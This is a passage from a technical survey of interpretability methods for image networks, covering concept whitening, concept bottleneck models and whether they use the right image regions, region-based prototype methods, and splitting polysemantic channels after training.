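G is the gradient of the loss (the objective with its sign reversed) and η is the step size. Since Aᵀ = −A, the matrix in front of Q is a rotation, so multiplying by it keeps Q orthogonal. In the worked example, if Q starts as the identity after the rescaling step, the entries of A are 0 and ±3.16, and a step with η = 0.1 turns both axes by 18 of the required 45 degrees. Once they have turned the full 45 degrees, A is zero and the updates stop.

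Chen and colleagues take this route because problems of this general type are NP-hard, meaning that no fast way to solve all of them exactly is known. This particular problem is easier if an image's score is a plain average. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, treat a closely related problem, with one label for each axis, and point out that the best rotation has an exact formula. If the columns of M are the concept averages after whitening, and M = USVᵀ is its singular value decomposition (a standard way of factoring a matrix), the best rotation is Q = UVᵀ. The formula does not apply to Chen and colleagues' scores, which depend on the largest activations in a map, because the rotation can change which activations are largest.

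If the concepts are not perpendicular after whitening, the exact formula gives axes that match them only approximately. For the averages (2, 1) and (1, 1), the best rotation puts the first axis 14 degrees from its concept and the second 31 degrees from its concept. Each concept produces a false reading of 0.54 on the other's axis. The first concept is closer to its axis only because its average lies further from the origin.

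Łazęcka and Szczurek prove that such compromises are unavoidable unless the labels' directions are already perpendicular after whitening. Otherwise, requiring uncorrelated axes lowers the total alignment between axes and labels. In this example the total is 3.07, compared with 3.29 if each axis could point directly at its concept. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem for pairs such as "airplane" and "sky", and suggest that full decorrelation may be too strict for some tasks.

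### Fitting it into training

The network learns to classify its main images while Q stays fixed. After every 20 batches, training switches to updating only Q, using a batch of images for each concept. The network computes μ and W from each batch and keeps running averages of them for use after training.

The concept images can come from a different dataset and need no labels for the main task. The module replaces an existing batch normalisation step, so training can start from a trained network and usually needs only one more pass through the data. The module needs large batches because it estimates every covariance from each batch. In their image experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used 256 images per batch for concept whitening and 32 for concept bottleneck models.

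### From a feature map to a score

A convolutional layer produces a vector for every position, so its output for n images can be arranged as a table with d rows and h·w·n columns. With the toy layer's 2 by 2 grid, 100 images would give 400 columns. Chen and colleagues whiten and rotate each column, then convert the table back into grids. After training, each labelled axis has its own feature map, which shows where in the image the network detects that axis's concept.

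To update Q, the method still needs one score per image and axis. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of reducing a feature map to this score. The table's example is a 4 by 4 map with an activation of 8 at one position and −1 everywhere else. The other columns contain the AUC for three concepts in a ResNet-18, with the module in layer 2 and in layer 16.

| Score | Example | Airplane | Bed | Person |
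|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all values | −0.44 | 0.820, 0.981 | 0.687, 0.853 | 0.714, 0.918 |
| Largest value | 8 | 0.716, 0.992 | 0.589, 0.904 | 0.759, 0.969 |
| Mean of positive values | 8 | 0.798, 0.992 | 0.614, 0.924 | 0.757, 0.968 |
| Max-pooling, then mean | 1.25 | 0.818, 0.993 | 0.692, 0.906 | 0.757, 0.966 |

Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block. With 2 by 2 blocks, the example map becomes 8, −1, −1 and −1, which average 1.25. The plain mean suits colours and textures, which cover much of an image, while the largest value suits objects, which usually appear in one place. Max-pooling followed by the mean behaves like the plain mean in early layers, where the large maps leave many blocks, and like the largest value in deep layers, where few blocks remain. Chen and colleagues chose this combination for that reason, and it came first or within 0.003 of first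 in every case except "bed" in layer 16.

However, the rest of the network receives the whole map, not the pooled score. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that whole maps from a concept-whitened layer contained more information about other concepts than the pooled scores did. An axis can therefore rank images well by its concept even when its map contains a good deal of information about others.

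### Accuracy and separation

Chen and colleagues replaced one batch normalisation step in each of four networks trained on Places365 scene photographs. For each run they picked three of the 80 object types in MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and used crops of those objects as concept images. The table shows averages over five runs and over the different layers they modified. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the correct scene is among the network's first five guesses.

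| Network | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6 → 53.3 | 84.2 → 83.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5 → 53.9 | 84.6 → 84.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7 → 54.9 | 85.1 → 85.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3 → 55.5 | 85.2 → 85.6 |

All the changes in accuracy are under one percentage point, though the modified networks had an extra pass through the training images, which may hide a small loss. Going from three concepts to nine lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than another half a point. A small drop is plausible because whitening and rotation are reversible and so destroy no information. However, they change the axes on which a following ReLU acts, so the network has to relearn some of its processing.

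Concept whitening has also lowered accuracy only slightly outside photography. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (Joseph, Kiem and colleagues, 2025) used it in networks that classify crystals by how their layers stack. Accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 85.6% for batch normalisation. The drop was larger by one measure on a small medical dataset. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Hou, Xu and Chen, 2024) trained networks to tell melanomas from harmless moles using 827 images from the Derm7pt collection. With concept whitening, the diagnostic AUC fell from 89.5% to 86.5%, though accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 83.9%.

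The effect on separation was much larger. In the seven-concept test where the similarity ratio fell from 0.94 to 0.35, the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts fell from 0.74 to 0.05. Unlike the ratio, this average is not divided by the similarity within each concept. The ordinary network stayed at 0.74 even when trained with the same concept labels and an extra penalty for misclassifying the concepts.

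The rotation does not change angles, so this separation must come almost entirely from whitening, which uses no concept labels. Chen and colleagues did not test whitening alone, but it should produce about the same ratio. The labels add a name for each chosen axis.

### How pure the axes are

Chen and colleagues tested purity by training axes for 14 object types, seven at a time, and measuring how well each axis ranked its own object above the other 79 types. They did this at eight depths in ResNet-18 and compared the axes with the best single filter and with TCAV and IBD, two methods for finding concept vectors in a trained network. The whitened axes were generally the purest.

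The comparison with concept vectors was not quite fair. Chen and colleagues trained the TCAV and IBD vectors to separate crops of the target object from random scene photographs, but tested them on separating crops of the target from crops of other objects. A vector that had partly learned "close-up of an object" would do well in training and badly in the test. The error bars come from splitting the test images into five parts, not from retraining the networks, so they don't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

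Axes can also be uncorrelated without separating the concepts. Whitening removes any correlation between the airplane axis and the other axes, but the other axes may still be correlated with the presence of airplanes, as in the example where each concept had a reading of 0.54 on the other's axis. This is one reason a layer can have a high oracle impurity score, as defined by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, even when its axes rank their own concepts well.

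Medical images are harder because a single image often shows several concepts at once. A skin lesion may have both a bluish-white veil and irregular streaks, with no labels showing where each one is. If the whole image is used as an example of both, the two axes are fitted to much the same activations. Hou and colleagues first train a separate network to recognise the concepts from image-level labels, then use its activations to make a mask of the positions that matter most for each concept. They fit Q using only those positions.

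On Derm7pt, with 12 concepts, the average AUC of the concept axes was 77.4%. On SkinCon, another collection of skin photographs, it was 78.1% for 22 concepts. Both results beat plain concept whitening, TCAV and single filters. Hou and colleagues also tried other masks on Derm7pt:

| Positions used to fit the rotation | Concept AUC (%) | Diagnosis AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 74.8 | 87.0 |
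| Weighted towards the centre | 74.9 | 87.2 |
| Random | 75.9 | 87.8 |
| The lesion | 75.6 | 87.9 |
| Concept mask | 77.4 | 88.6 |

The concept mask worked best, but random masks achieved more than 40% of its improvement in concept AUC. Hou and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, since hiding random parts of an image is a common way to make training more robust. They give no margins of error for this comparison, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance. Even with the concept mask, the AUC was in the high 0.70s, far below the 0.91 to 0.99 that Chen and colleagues reported for airplanes, beds and people in layer 16.

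### What an axis holds at different depths

An early layer cannot recognise an airplane, so its airplane axis responds to simpler features. When Chen and colleagues put the module in layer 2 of ResNet-18, the images that scored highest on the airplane axis had white or grey objects on a blue background. Those that scored highest on the bed axis had warm colours, and those on the person axis had dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. The horse axis responded to legs in layer 12 and to the horse's body in layer 16.

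Chen and colleagues use this to follow individual images through the network. A picture of a blue bed ranked higher on the airplane axis than on the bed axis in early layers, but lower in deeper ones. A picture of a sunset with no airplane in it went from high on the bed axis in early layers to high on the airplane axis in deeper ones. They suggest that the network detects airplanes partly by the sky. The sunset's high rank also means that the deep airplane axis doesn't represent only airplanes.

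These early-layer descriptions depend on how the method scores a map. With the plain mean instead of max-pooling, the person axis in layer 2 responded most to dense textures. With the largest value, the bed axis responded to boundaries between colours. Several simple patterns evidently go with beds, and the choice of score affects which one the axis responds to. The paths through the layers have another weakness. Chen and colleagues modified one layer at a time, so each point on a path comes from a different network, retrained with its module at a different depth.

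### The skin-lesion case

Once an axis is labelled with a concept, we can test whether the network uses that concept. Chen and colleagues shuffle the axis's values among the test images and divide the network's loss after shuffling by its loss before. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling did not change the loss. On Places365, the airplane axis was important for recognising airfields and irrelevant for recognising bedrooms.

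They then applied the method to classifying 9,058 images of skin lesions from the ISIC archive as malignant or not. ISIC has few labels that could serve as concepts, so they used "patient under 20" and "lesion at least 10 mm across". Balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' accuracies, was 71.7% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 72.3% for one with the module. The age axis had an importance of about 1, and the size axis was more important than roughly three quarters of the layer's 512 axes.

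The most important axis was number 76, which had no label. Chen and colleagues examined it and six other axes, and the image regions that activated it seemed to lie along the borders of lesions more consistently than those for the other six. Doctors consider an irregular border a major sign of melanoma, and a stronger one than size. In Duke Today's *accurate neural network computer vision without black box* (2020), Rudin says that the method "revealed a shortcoming in the dataset", which has no labels for borders.

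This is a good way to find candidates for new concepts, but the finding is tentative. It rests on ten images per axis, and Chen and colleagues had no border labels to check it against. The age result is also ambiguous, because the network may not use age, or it may use signs of age from other axes.

### Axes without labels

The most obvious limitation is that most axes have no labels. In the skin-lesion case, only two of the 512 axes had them, and even the experiments with nine concepts labeled only a small fraction of the axes in a deep layer. Rotating the unlabeled axes among themselves would not change the objective, so only ordinary training could make them interpretable. Bau and colleagues showed that an arbitrary rotation can remove most of a layer's interpretable channels. Concept whitening may therefore make many axes harder to interpret even as it makes a few clearer.

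Each additional labelled axis needs its own example images, ideally cropped to the concept, and the most relevant concept may have no labels, as in the ISIC case. If the main images don't contain the concept, the axis also responds to similar-looking things. In Places365, the "umbrella" axis responded to tents and the "bench" axis to wooden slats. A longer list of concepts would also contain more pairs like "airplane" and "sky", for which perpendicular axes are a poor fit.

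### What a rotation cannot change

Only the rotation matrix Q is updated while the concept images are in use, so those images never directly train the filters. If a layer responds identically to buses and lorries, no rotation will separate them. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the alternating scheme but adds a loss that trains the activations to reflect the relations between concepts.

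The original restriction has some merit. With a rotation, an airplane axis in layer 2 shows what the layer had learned for its own task, which is what Chen and colleagues wanted to find out. If the concept images also trained the filters, the axis might show only that those images had taught the layer about airplanes.

If the labels determine only a rotation, the network may not need retraining. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which applies concept whitening to networks that process molecules, lists the new training phase and the change of architecture among the method's drawbacks. Łazęcka and Szczurek avoided both by computing the whitening and the rotation directly from the representations of three trained image models, CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT, using 2,000 photographs and labels for 20 classes of animal. The new axes matched the labels much more closely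 than the best original dimensions did, and applying the inverse transformation recovers the original representation. Łazęcka and Szczurek did not test their approach on the feature maps of a convolutional layer, where every position has its own vector and a concept may appear in only a few positions.

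## Dividing feature maps by image region

Methods that divide a feature map by channels, groups of channels or rotated axes apply the same division at every position in the grid. But different things usually appear in different parts of an image. Even if a layer's channels respond to both beaks and wheels, we can separate the two in a given image by using the values of all the channels where the bird is for the beak, and where the car is for the wheel.

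In the toy layer from the first section, the wheel reading is 4.24 at the wheel and a false 1.41 at the beak. A classifier that adds up the readings over the whole image gets a quarter of its wheel score from the beak. Reading only the bottom right position, where the wheel is, removes this error without changing any filters. Finding the correct position is difficult because most training labels list what an image contains but not where the objects are.

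### Bottleneck models that look in the wrong place

Much of the recent work on this problem began with concept bottleneck models. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines them as f(g(x)), where g predicts the concepts in an image x and f predicts the class from those concepts alone. They were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and their predictions seem easy to explain. For example, a model might identify a bird from its white tail and hooked beak. But this explanation is misleading if g predicts "white tail" without using the part of the image that shows the tail.

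Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* using saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. On the CUB bird photographs, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. The researchers warn that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to bottleneck models, so these maps are only preliminary evidence of a problem.

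They also found that a concept's learned value can contain information about other things. They trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using a single concept. When f and g were trained together, the learned value predicted the grade better than the concept's true value did. The typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50 grades with the learned value, depending on the concept, and between 0.59 and 0.80 with the true value.

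*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* describes a more direct test. The researchers trained models on CUB, on everyday photographs from COCO with ten kinds of object, and on drawings of squares and triangles. They blacked out either a concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept, and measured how much the predicted probability of the first concept changed. In the CUB bird images, they blacked out pixels within 30% of the image's width from the centre of a body part, except those closer to another part.

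| Images | Average change, own region hidden | Average change, unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| COCO objects | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Drawings | 0.500 | 0.052 |

On CUB, predictions changed by about the same amount on average whichever part was hidden. These averages include concepts that are absent from the image, whose predictions may stay near zero whatever the mask covers. But the researchers also checked just the confident predictions for tail colour and shape, and even large masks over the tail did not change those much.

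The models mostly used the correct region in the drawings, perhaps because the shape on the left gives no information about the shape on the right. In CUB, by contrast, all training images of a species have the same concept labels, as Margeloiu and colleagues point out. A bird's label can include "white tail" even if a branch hides the tail, so training rewards a network for recognising the species from any part and inferring the other concepts.

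*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* also gives a bound on how well such inference can work. Suppose s clues from other concepts each predict the target with an error of at most α, and each clue is present in at least a share β of images. If the clues occur independently, some detector that never looks at the target has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

With four clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the bound is 0.11, so a tail detector could be right 89% of the time without any visual information from the tail itself. The paper therefore recommends training data with many combinations of concepts.

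It also recommends two newer kinds of bottleneck model that represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number, but its results don't support this well. On the drawings, hiding the right shape changed both models' predictions by 0.38, and hiding an unrelated shape changed them nearly as much, by 0.36 and 0.33. On COCO, hiding the object itself changed their predictions by only 0.024.

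### The role of average pooling

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* that average pooling mixes the features of different image regions. A bottleneck model usually averages a layer's activation vectors over all positions before predicting concepts.

A result from Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, makes this more precise. Averaging and taking a dot product can be done in either order, so for a concept with weights w and a layer with vectors h₁ to h_R at its R positions,

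w · (1/R) Σ hᵣ = (1/R) Σ (w · hᵣ)

The pooled score is the average of the concept's readings at every position, so all positions count equally. If horses usually stand in pasture, training can raise the "horse" score by giving positive readings to grass, and the pooled score doesn't show which readings came from the grass and which from the horse.

### Factorising and clustering a trained layer

The simplest methods look for regions in a network that is already trained. The factorisation by Collins and colleagues, which they tested on the convolutional networks VGG and ResNet, starts with the table A that has one row per position and one column per channel. It approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

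A ≈ HW, with no negative entries in H or W

Each of the k rows of W is a pattern across channels. Each column of H gives the strength of one pattern at every position, so it can be reshaped into a heat map. For the toy layer with k = 2, the factorisation is exact:

| Pattern | Channels (row of W) | Positions (column of H) |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4, 2, 0 | 1 at top left, 0 elsewhere |
| Wheel | 0, 3, 3 | 1 at bottom right, 0 elsewhere |

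Channel 2 appears in both patterns, but their heat maps don't overlap. Not allowing negative entries suits layers that end in a ReLU. It also makes the patterns easier to interpret, because they can't cancel each other out. Stacking the rows of several images in one table gives the images shared patterns, so one pattern can mark elephants' legs in every picture.

The user chooses the number of patterns, k, which determines what counts as a concept. On photographs of a gymnast, one pattern covered most of the body. Two patterns separated the midsection from the limbs, three separated the arms from the legs, and a fourth marked the beam. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence of a hierarchy in the layer. But with k = 1, the only pattern may cover the background instead of the object. People also still have to name the patterns, and the heat maps are coarse because deep layers have small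 grids.

Boubekki and Clemmensen use clustering instead, which assigns each position to exactly one pattern. They take a trained ResNet-34, enlarge the outputs of several blocks of layers to the same grid, rescale them and join them into one vector per position. The k-means algorithm then finds a few typical vectors for each class and assigns each position to the nearest one. The predicted class is the one whose clusters contain the most positions.

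On CUB, with ten clusters for each of the 200 species, this rule was right for 75.2% of test images using only the last block, compared with 79.1% for the original network. Adding the two blocks before it produced more detailed maps but lowered accuracy to 52.8%. The last block's information was still available, so the extra features must have changed which positions the algorithm treated as similar. Boubekki and Clemmensen did not compare the clusters with labelled body parts, so the evidence that the clusters match concepts is mainly example images.

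### Pulling concepts towards their parts

Huang and colleagues want models to use the right image region for each named concept. They first measured how badly ordinary bottleneck models do this. For each concept, they drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around the peak of its heat map and checked whether the box contained the labelled location of the concept's body part. The trustworthiness score is the percentage of cases in which it did.

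Ordinary bottleneck models scored between 18.9 and 26.2 on five convolutional networks and between 11.7 and 13.7 on three transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across them. The box covers about 16% of an image 224 pixels wide, a common size for such networks, so the transformers' heat maps were no better at finding the part than a randomly placed box.

Their own model replaces average pooling with 2,000 learned vectors called prototypes. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to the feature map's vector at any position, and the model predicts each concept from these activations. A concept's map averages the maps of its ten most important prototypes.

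A further loss uses the fact that "yellow beak" and "hooked beak" belong to the same part. Let k_c be the centre of concept c's map, meaning its average position weighted by activation, and let T be the number of parts. The loss is

L = (1/T) Σ_same part ‖k_c − k_c′‖² − (1/T²) Σ_different parts ‖k_c − k_c′‖²

Both sums count each pair of concepts in both directions. Suppose the centres of "yellow beak" and "hooked beak" are at (1, 1) and (1, 3), and "white tail" is at (6, 6). The squared distance between the beak concepts is 4, and their squared distances to the tail are 50 and 34. The loss is 8/2 − 168/4, or −38. If "hooked beak" moves to (1, 1), the loss falls to −50.

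The loss doesn't use the labelled locations of parts, only the knowledge of which concepts belong to the same part. A drawback is that it always rewards more distance between different parts, even between a beak and a forehead that are next to each other. The losses for correct predictions have to counteract this.

Two more losses keep the layer's grid aligned with the picture. One makes the similarities between positions in the last layer match those between the corresponding positions in an early layer. The other requires the layer's output to flip or rotate with the image. The table shows how adding each part of the method affects the trustworthiness score (listed first) and classification accuracy (second), both in percent.

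| Model | ResNet-34 (convolutional) | DeiT-S (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 21.1, 79.1 | 12.4, 79.6 |
| Prototypes instead of pooling | 43.2, 80.3 | 34.5, 81.1 |
| Also aligned with an early layer | 52.4, 80.0 | 37.4, 81.0 |
| Also grouped by part | 64.1, 80.4 | 43.1, 80.8 |
| Also aligned under flips and rotations | 70.5, 81.1 | 46.3, 81.5 |

Replacing pooling improved both networks more than any other change, and accuracy rose slightly. The comparison with the ordinary models is not entirely fair, because their heat maps came from Grad-CAM++, a general-purpose saliency method, while the new model used its own prototype maps, which the grouping loss directly trains. Blacking out the relevant part of the image is a better test. This reduced accuracy at predicting concepts significantly more in the full model than in the version without the extra losses, so the full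 model relied more on the right region.

### Competition for positions

Another way to divide the grid is to make concepts compete for each position through a softmax, as PIP-Net's channels do:

share of concept i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of concept i at that position. With two concepts, "beak" and "wing", on a 3 by 3 map, the result might look like this:

| Row of the map | Beak scores | Wing scores | Beak's share |
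|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.98, 0.73, 0.50 |
| Middle | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 3 | 0.73, 0.12, 0.05 |
| Bottom | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 2 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.12 |

The beak scores 1 at the centre, but its share there is only 0.12 because the wing scores higher, so competition suppresses the interference. If each position then goes to the concept with the larger share, the beak gets three positions and the wing gets four.

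At the other two positions, the top right and bottom left, neither concept is present and their scores are tied. The shares still have to add up to 1, so each concept gets half. Adding a "background" concept with a score of 3 at these positions would reduce the shares of "beak" and "wing" to 0.05 each. Competition therefore works properly only if some concept covers the rest of the image.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses competition between concepts to train a convolutional network without human concept labels. A language model writes a list of concepts such as "black beak", and each concept gets one prototype. CLIP, a model that scores how well images match text, picks the most likely concepts for each patch of the image. The prototypes of these concepts compete for the patch through a softmax, and their weighted average helps predict the class.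 This trains the prototypes to match particular patches.

The final concept predictions still use average pooling, not the prototypes. Another loss compares two maps for each concept. The first shows how similar each position is to the concept's prototype, and the second shows how much each position contributes to the concept's prediction. The loss pushes the second map towards the first. In this model, a position's contribution is proportional to the dot product in Boubekki and Clemmensen's formula, so training reduces contributions from the wrong positions but does not rule them out.

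The table compares the model with Label-free CBM, an earlier model that also gets its concepts from language and vision-language models. All values are percentages. "Part found" is how often the highlighted area contained the part's labelled point, and "box covered" is the share of the part's bounding box inside the highlighted area.

| Measure | Birds (CUB) | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Part found | 65.3 → 72.4 | 38.3 → 71.6 |
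| Box covered | 37.6 → 51.2 | 26.8 → 53.2 |
| IoU with the box | 28.3 → 29.7 | 18.2 → 30.4 |
| Class accuracy | 73.2 → 75.2 | 70.2 → 79.3 |

The improvement on cars is clear. On birds, the highlighted areas covered much more of the boxes but the IoU barely rose, which suggests the areas mostly got bigger. A bigger area is also more likely to contain the labelled point.

Jeon and colleagues also blacked out each concept's box. On birds, the concept's score fell to 79% of its original value on average, compared with 87% for Label-free CBM. This is progress, but the score should have fallen much further if the model relied only on the right region. They acknowledge that their method inherits CLIP's biases and that CLIP is not designed to recognise such detailed concepts. *SL-CBM*, by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, also aims to tie a bottleneck model's concepts to the right places.

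*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), a method for transformers, uses the strictest competition. It starts with DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels, and leaves it unchanged while learning 1,024 prototypes. A prototype's score at a position is the negative squared distance between the prototype and the position's vector. The method first divides each position among all the prototypes and keeps the 16 with the largest average share for that image. These 16 then compete again, and the method assigns each position entirely to the winner.

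A small decoder reconstructs DINOv2's summary of the whole image from the winners, their positions and a short description of each winner's appearance. A simple classifier correctly classified 83.2% of ImageNet images using the reconstructed summary, compared with 83.4% using DINOv2's own. In a study with 120 participants, people who saw examples of a concept picked the matching region in a new image 69% of the time, compared with 60% for PIP-Net and 25% for guessing.

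These results may not hold for convolutional networks, since DINOv2's features may be easier to divide into parts. But the competition requires only one vector per position, which a convolutional layer also provides.

### Concepts without a region of their own

This approach has the same problem with a red beak as PIP-Net does. Adding "red" to the example above, with a score of 4 at the top left, lowers the beak's share there from 0.98 to 0.50, although the beak's own score doesn't change. A winner-takes-all rule would have to drop one of the two concepts.

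The factorisation by Collins and colleagues is less rigid, because it can describe a position as a sum of patterns. It could in principle separate "red" from "beak" if the images also contained red wings and yellow beaks, but only if the layer represented a red beak as roughly the sum of its two properties. Collins and colleagues also interpret the patterns mainly as objects and parts.

One remedy is to let concepts share a region if they describe the same part, as Huang and colleagues do. "Yellow beak" and "hooked beak" then no longer compete for a region, but the channels still have to separate them. Jeon and colleagues use the same kind of compound concept. With 12 body parts and ten colours, this would require 120 concepts for colour alone, none of which would represent "red" in general. Removing redness from the network would therefore require editing 12 concepts.

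Pardyl and colleagues separate the identity of a part from its appearance. After the competition, they average the vectors in a concept's region, scale this average and the concept's prototype to length 1, and subtract the prototype from the average. They store the difference as a code called an attribute, which describes, for example, how one beak differs from a typical beak. Classification accuracy fell by 12.2 percentage points when they left out the attributes and used only the parts and their locations.

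However, an attribute is a code made of 16 choices from 64 options each, not a readable label such as "red". This allows more than 10²⁸ codes for a single concept, so one code could contain the colour, the texture and much about the species. Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes retain some information about an image's class. Their solution preserves information that the competition would otherwise discard, but the properties inside the attribute are still mixed.

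Scenes pose a different problem because a concept such as "bedroom" describes the whole photograph, while "bed" describes only part of it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* treats the whole image as the region of a scene concept, so any detector uses the right region by definition. This is consistent, but it means dividing the image doesn't help separate "bedroom" from "hotel room".

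DisParQ's result on the Places365 scene photographs is a better reply. A classifier was right 55.3% of the time using DisParQ's description and 55.4% using DINOv2's own summary. A description made of local pieces can therefore contain enough information to recognise scenes. But "bedroom" appears only in the classifier's answer, not as a concept in the layer, so DisParQ does without scene concepts.

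Position is equally unhelpful when two concepts look alike. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* gives an example from an object detector in which the representations of cars, buses and trucks overlap. Each vehicle occupies its own region of the image, but choosing between "car" and "truck" for that region may be little better than guessing.

### Information from outside the region

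Each position in a deep layer also depends on much more of the image than the patch it is supposed to represent. The part of the image that can affect a position, called its receptive field, grows with every convolution and can eventually cover the whole image. In a transformer, patches exchange information directly. The vector at the beak's position may therefore contain information about the wing, and reading only that vector does not remove it.

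*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* tested how much a concept's prediction could change when only pixels outside the concept's region were altered. On the drawings, the researchers searched for the outside changes that would shift the prediction most. With seven layers, the predicted probability could change by nearly 1, the maximum. The effect also grew with depth when the receptive field stayed the same size, so the researchers conclude that depth matters more than receptive field size.

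This experiment provides little evidence about methods that divide an image by region, though. An ordinary bottleneck model combines information from all positions before it predicts a concept, so pixels outside the concept's region can affect the prediction even if every receptive field is small. The search also produced unnatural images. In the ordinary masking test, hiding an unrelated shape changed the seven-layer model's predictions by only 0.05.

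Huang and colleagues' alignment losses make a position in the last layer more likely to represent the matching place in the image, but they don't shrink its receptive field. Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge that DisParQ's maps show where a concept won the competition, but don't prove that only those pixels caused it to win. Experiments that remove a concept from the description have the same weakness, because the remaining regions may still contain information about the missing part. A stricter test would black out the part in the original image and run the whole network again.

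## Splitting mixed channels after training

Most of the methods described so far train a network to separate its concepts, which produces a different network. If people want to know why a classifier already in use makes a certain mistake, a retrained version may not help, because it may not make that mistake. The alternative is to rearrange the trained network, without retraining it, so that each concept gets its own channel.

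The main advantage of splitting channels after training is that the network can keep its exact accuracy, whereas the single-filter loss more than tripled VGG-16's error rate at recognising one kind of animal. The concepts are also those the network learned for its own task, rather than ones that a loss function or a list of labels pushed it to learn. But because the network learns nothing new, splitting can't separate concepts that the network doesn't already distinguish.

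### Finding channels with two meanings

Hesse and colleagues start from class labels, which nearly every classifier has, and look for channels that matter to at least two classes. To measure how much a channel matters to a class, they multiply its activation at each position by the gradient of the class score (how fast the score rises as that activation rises) and add up the results:

attribution = Σ activation × ∂(class score) / ∂(activation)

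They tested the method on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Only an average and a weighted sum follow this layer, so a channel's attribution is its exact contribution to the score. A channel counts as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the total attribution for more than 75% of the class's training images. This is a strict criterion, because 3% is about 60 times an equal share among the layer's 2,048 channels.

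A channel can be relevant to two classes because it detects a feature they share. Two dog breeds may share a floppy-ear detector, for example, and splitting it would be a mistake. To check for this, Hesse and colleagues compute, for each class, the average contribution of every channel in the previous layer to the shared channel. If the two lists of contributions are similar, the channel probably detects the same thing in both classes. If their cosine similarity is below 0.5, Hesse and colleagues call the channel polysemantic.

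The threshold of 0.5 was picked by hand, with some help from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Almost all the pairs of classes below it had very different meanings, as expected if the channel responds to different things in each class. The test assumes that different concepts reach a channel through different channels in the previous layer. If those earlier channels already mix the two concepts, the contributions will look alike and the test will miss the mixed channel.

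### Rewiring a channel

Channel 2 of the toy layer has an activation of 2 at a beak and 3 at a wheel. Suppose its input comes from three earlier channels that detect hooks, rims and edges, each with a weight of 1.

| Image | Hook | Rim | Edge | Original channel | New beak channel | New wheel channel | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
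| Wheel | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

The cosine between the contributions (1.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2.5, 0.5) is 0.06, so the channel is polysemantic. Hesse and colleagues insert an extra layer with three copies of it. From the beak copy they delete the connections that mainly serve wheels, in this case the one from "rim". From the wheel copy they delete the connection from "hook". The connection from "edge" serves both equally, so both copies keep it and their sum counts it twice. The residual channel corrects this. It keeps only the shared connections, and the network subtracts it by giving it a weight of −1:

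original = beak channel + wheel channel − residual

This gives 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 for the beak and 0.5 + 3 − 0.5 = 3 for the wheel. The same is true of any other image because the weights add up to the original weights, so the network's output doesn't change.

A connection mainly serves wheels if its average contribution on wheel images, multiplied by a factor ρ between 0 and 1, still exceeds its contribution on beak images. The method tries several values of ρ on the training images and keeps the value that makes each new channel respond most strongly to its own class relative to the other.

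In the ResNet-50, channel 1660 was relevant to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". Its cosine was 0.47, so it only just passed the test. On new images, one of the split channels behaved almost like the original for clocks and barely responded to cauliflowers, and the other did the reverse. Hesse and colleagues also generated images that excite each channel as strongly as possible. The image for the original channel contained both clock parts and cauliflower patterns. Each new channel's image mostly showed only one of the two, though faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock channel's image.

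They then split every channel in the layer that met their definition. The table shows the average activation of the new channels as a percentage of the original channel's activation.

| Images | New channel 1 | New channel 2 | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Class 2 | −21% | 125% | 0% |

Each new channel responds to its own class and slightly negatively to the other. Negative values are possible because the recombination has to come before the ReLU. With a residual of 0, each row should add up to 100%, but the rows add up to 105% and 104%, and the paper doesn't explain why. The method's exactness follows from the weights, so it doesn't depend on these measurements.

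The results are a good sign, but they cover only images from the two classes used to make each split. Suppose channel 2 also responded to feathers. The connection that detects feathers isn't used to detect beaks or wheels, so all three copies would keep it, and both new channels would respond to feathers. The near-zero residual on images of clocks and cauliflowers doesn't rule this out. Hesse and colleagues suggest repeating the split to handle more concepts, but they did not test this.

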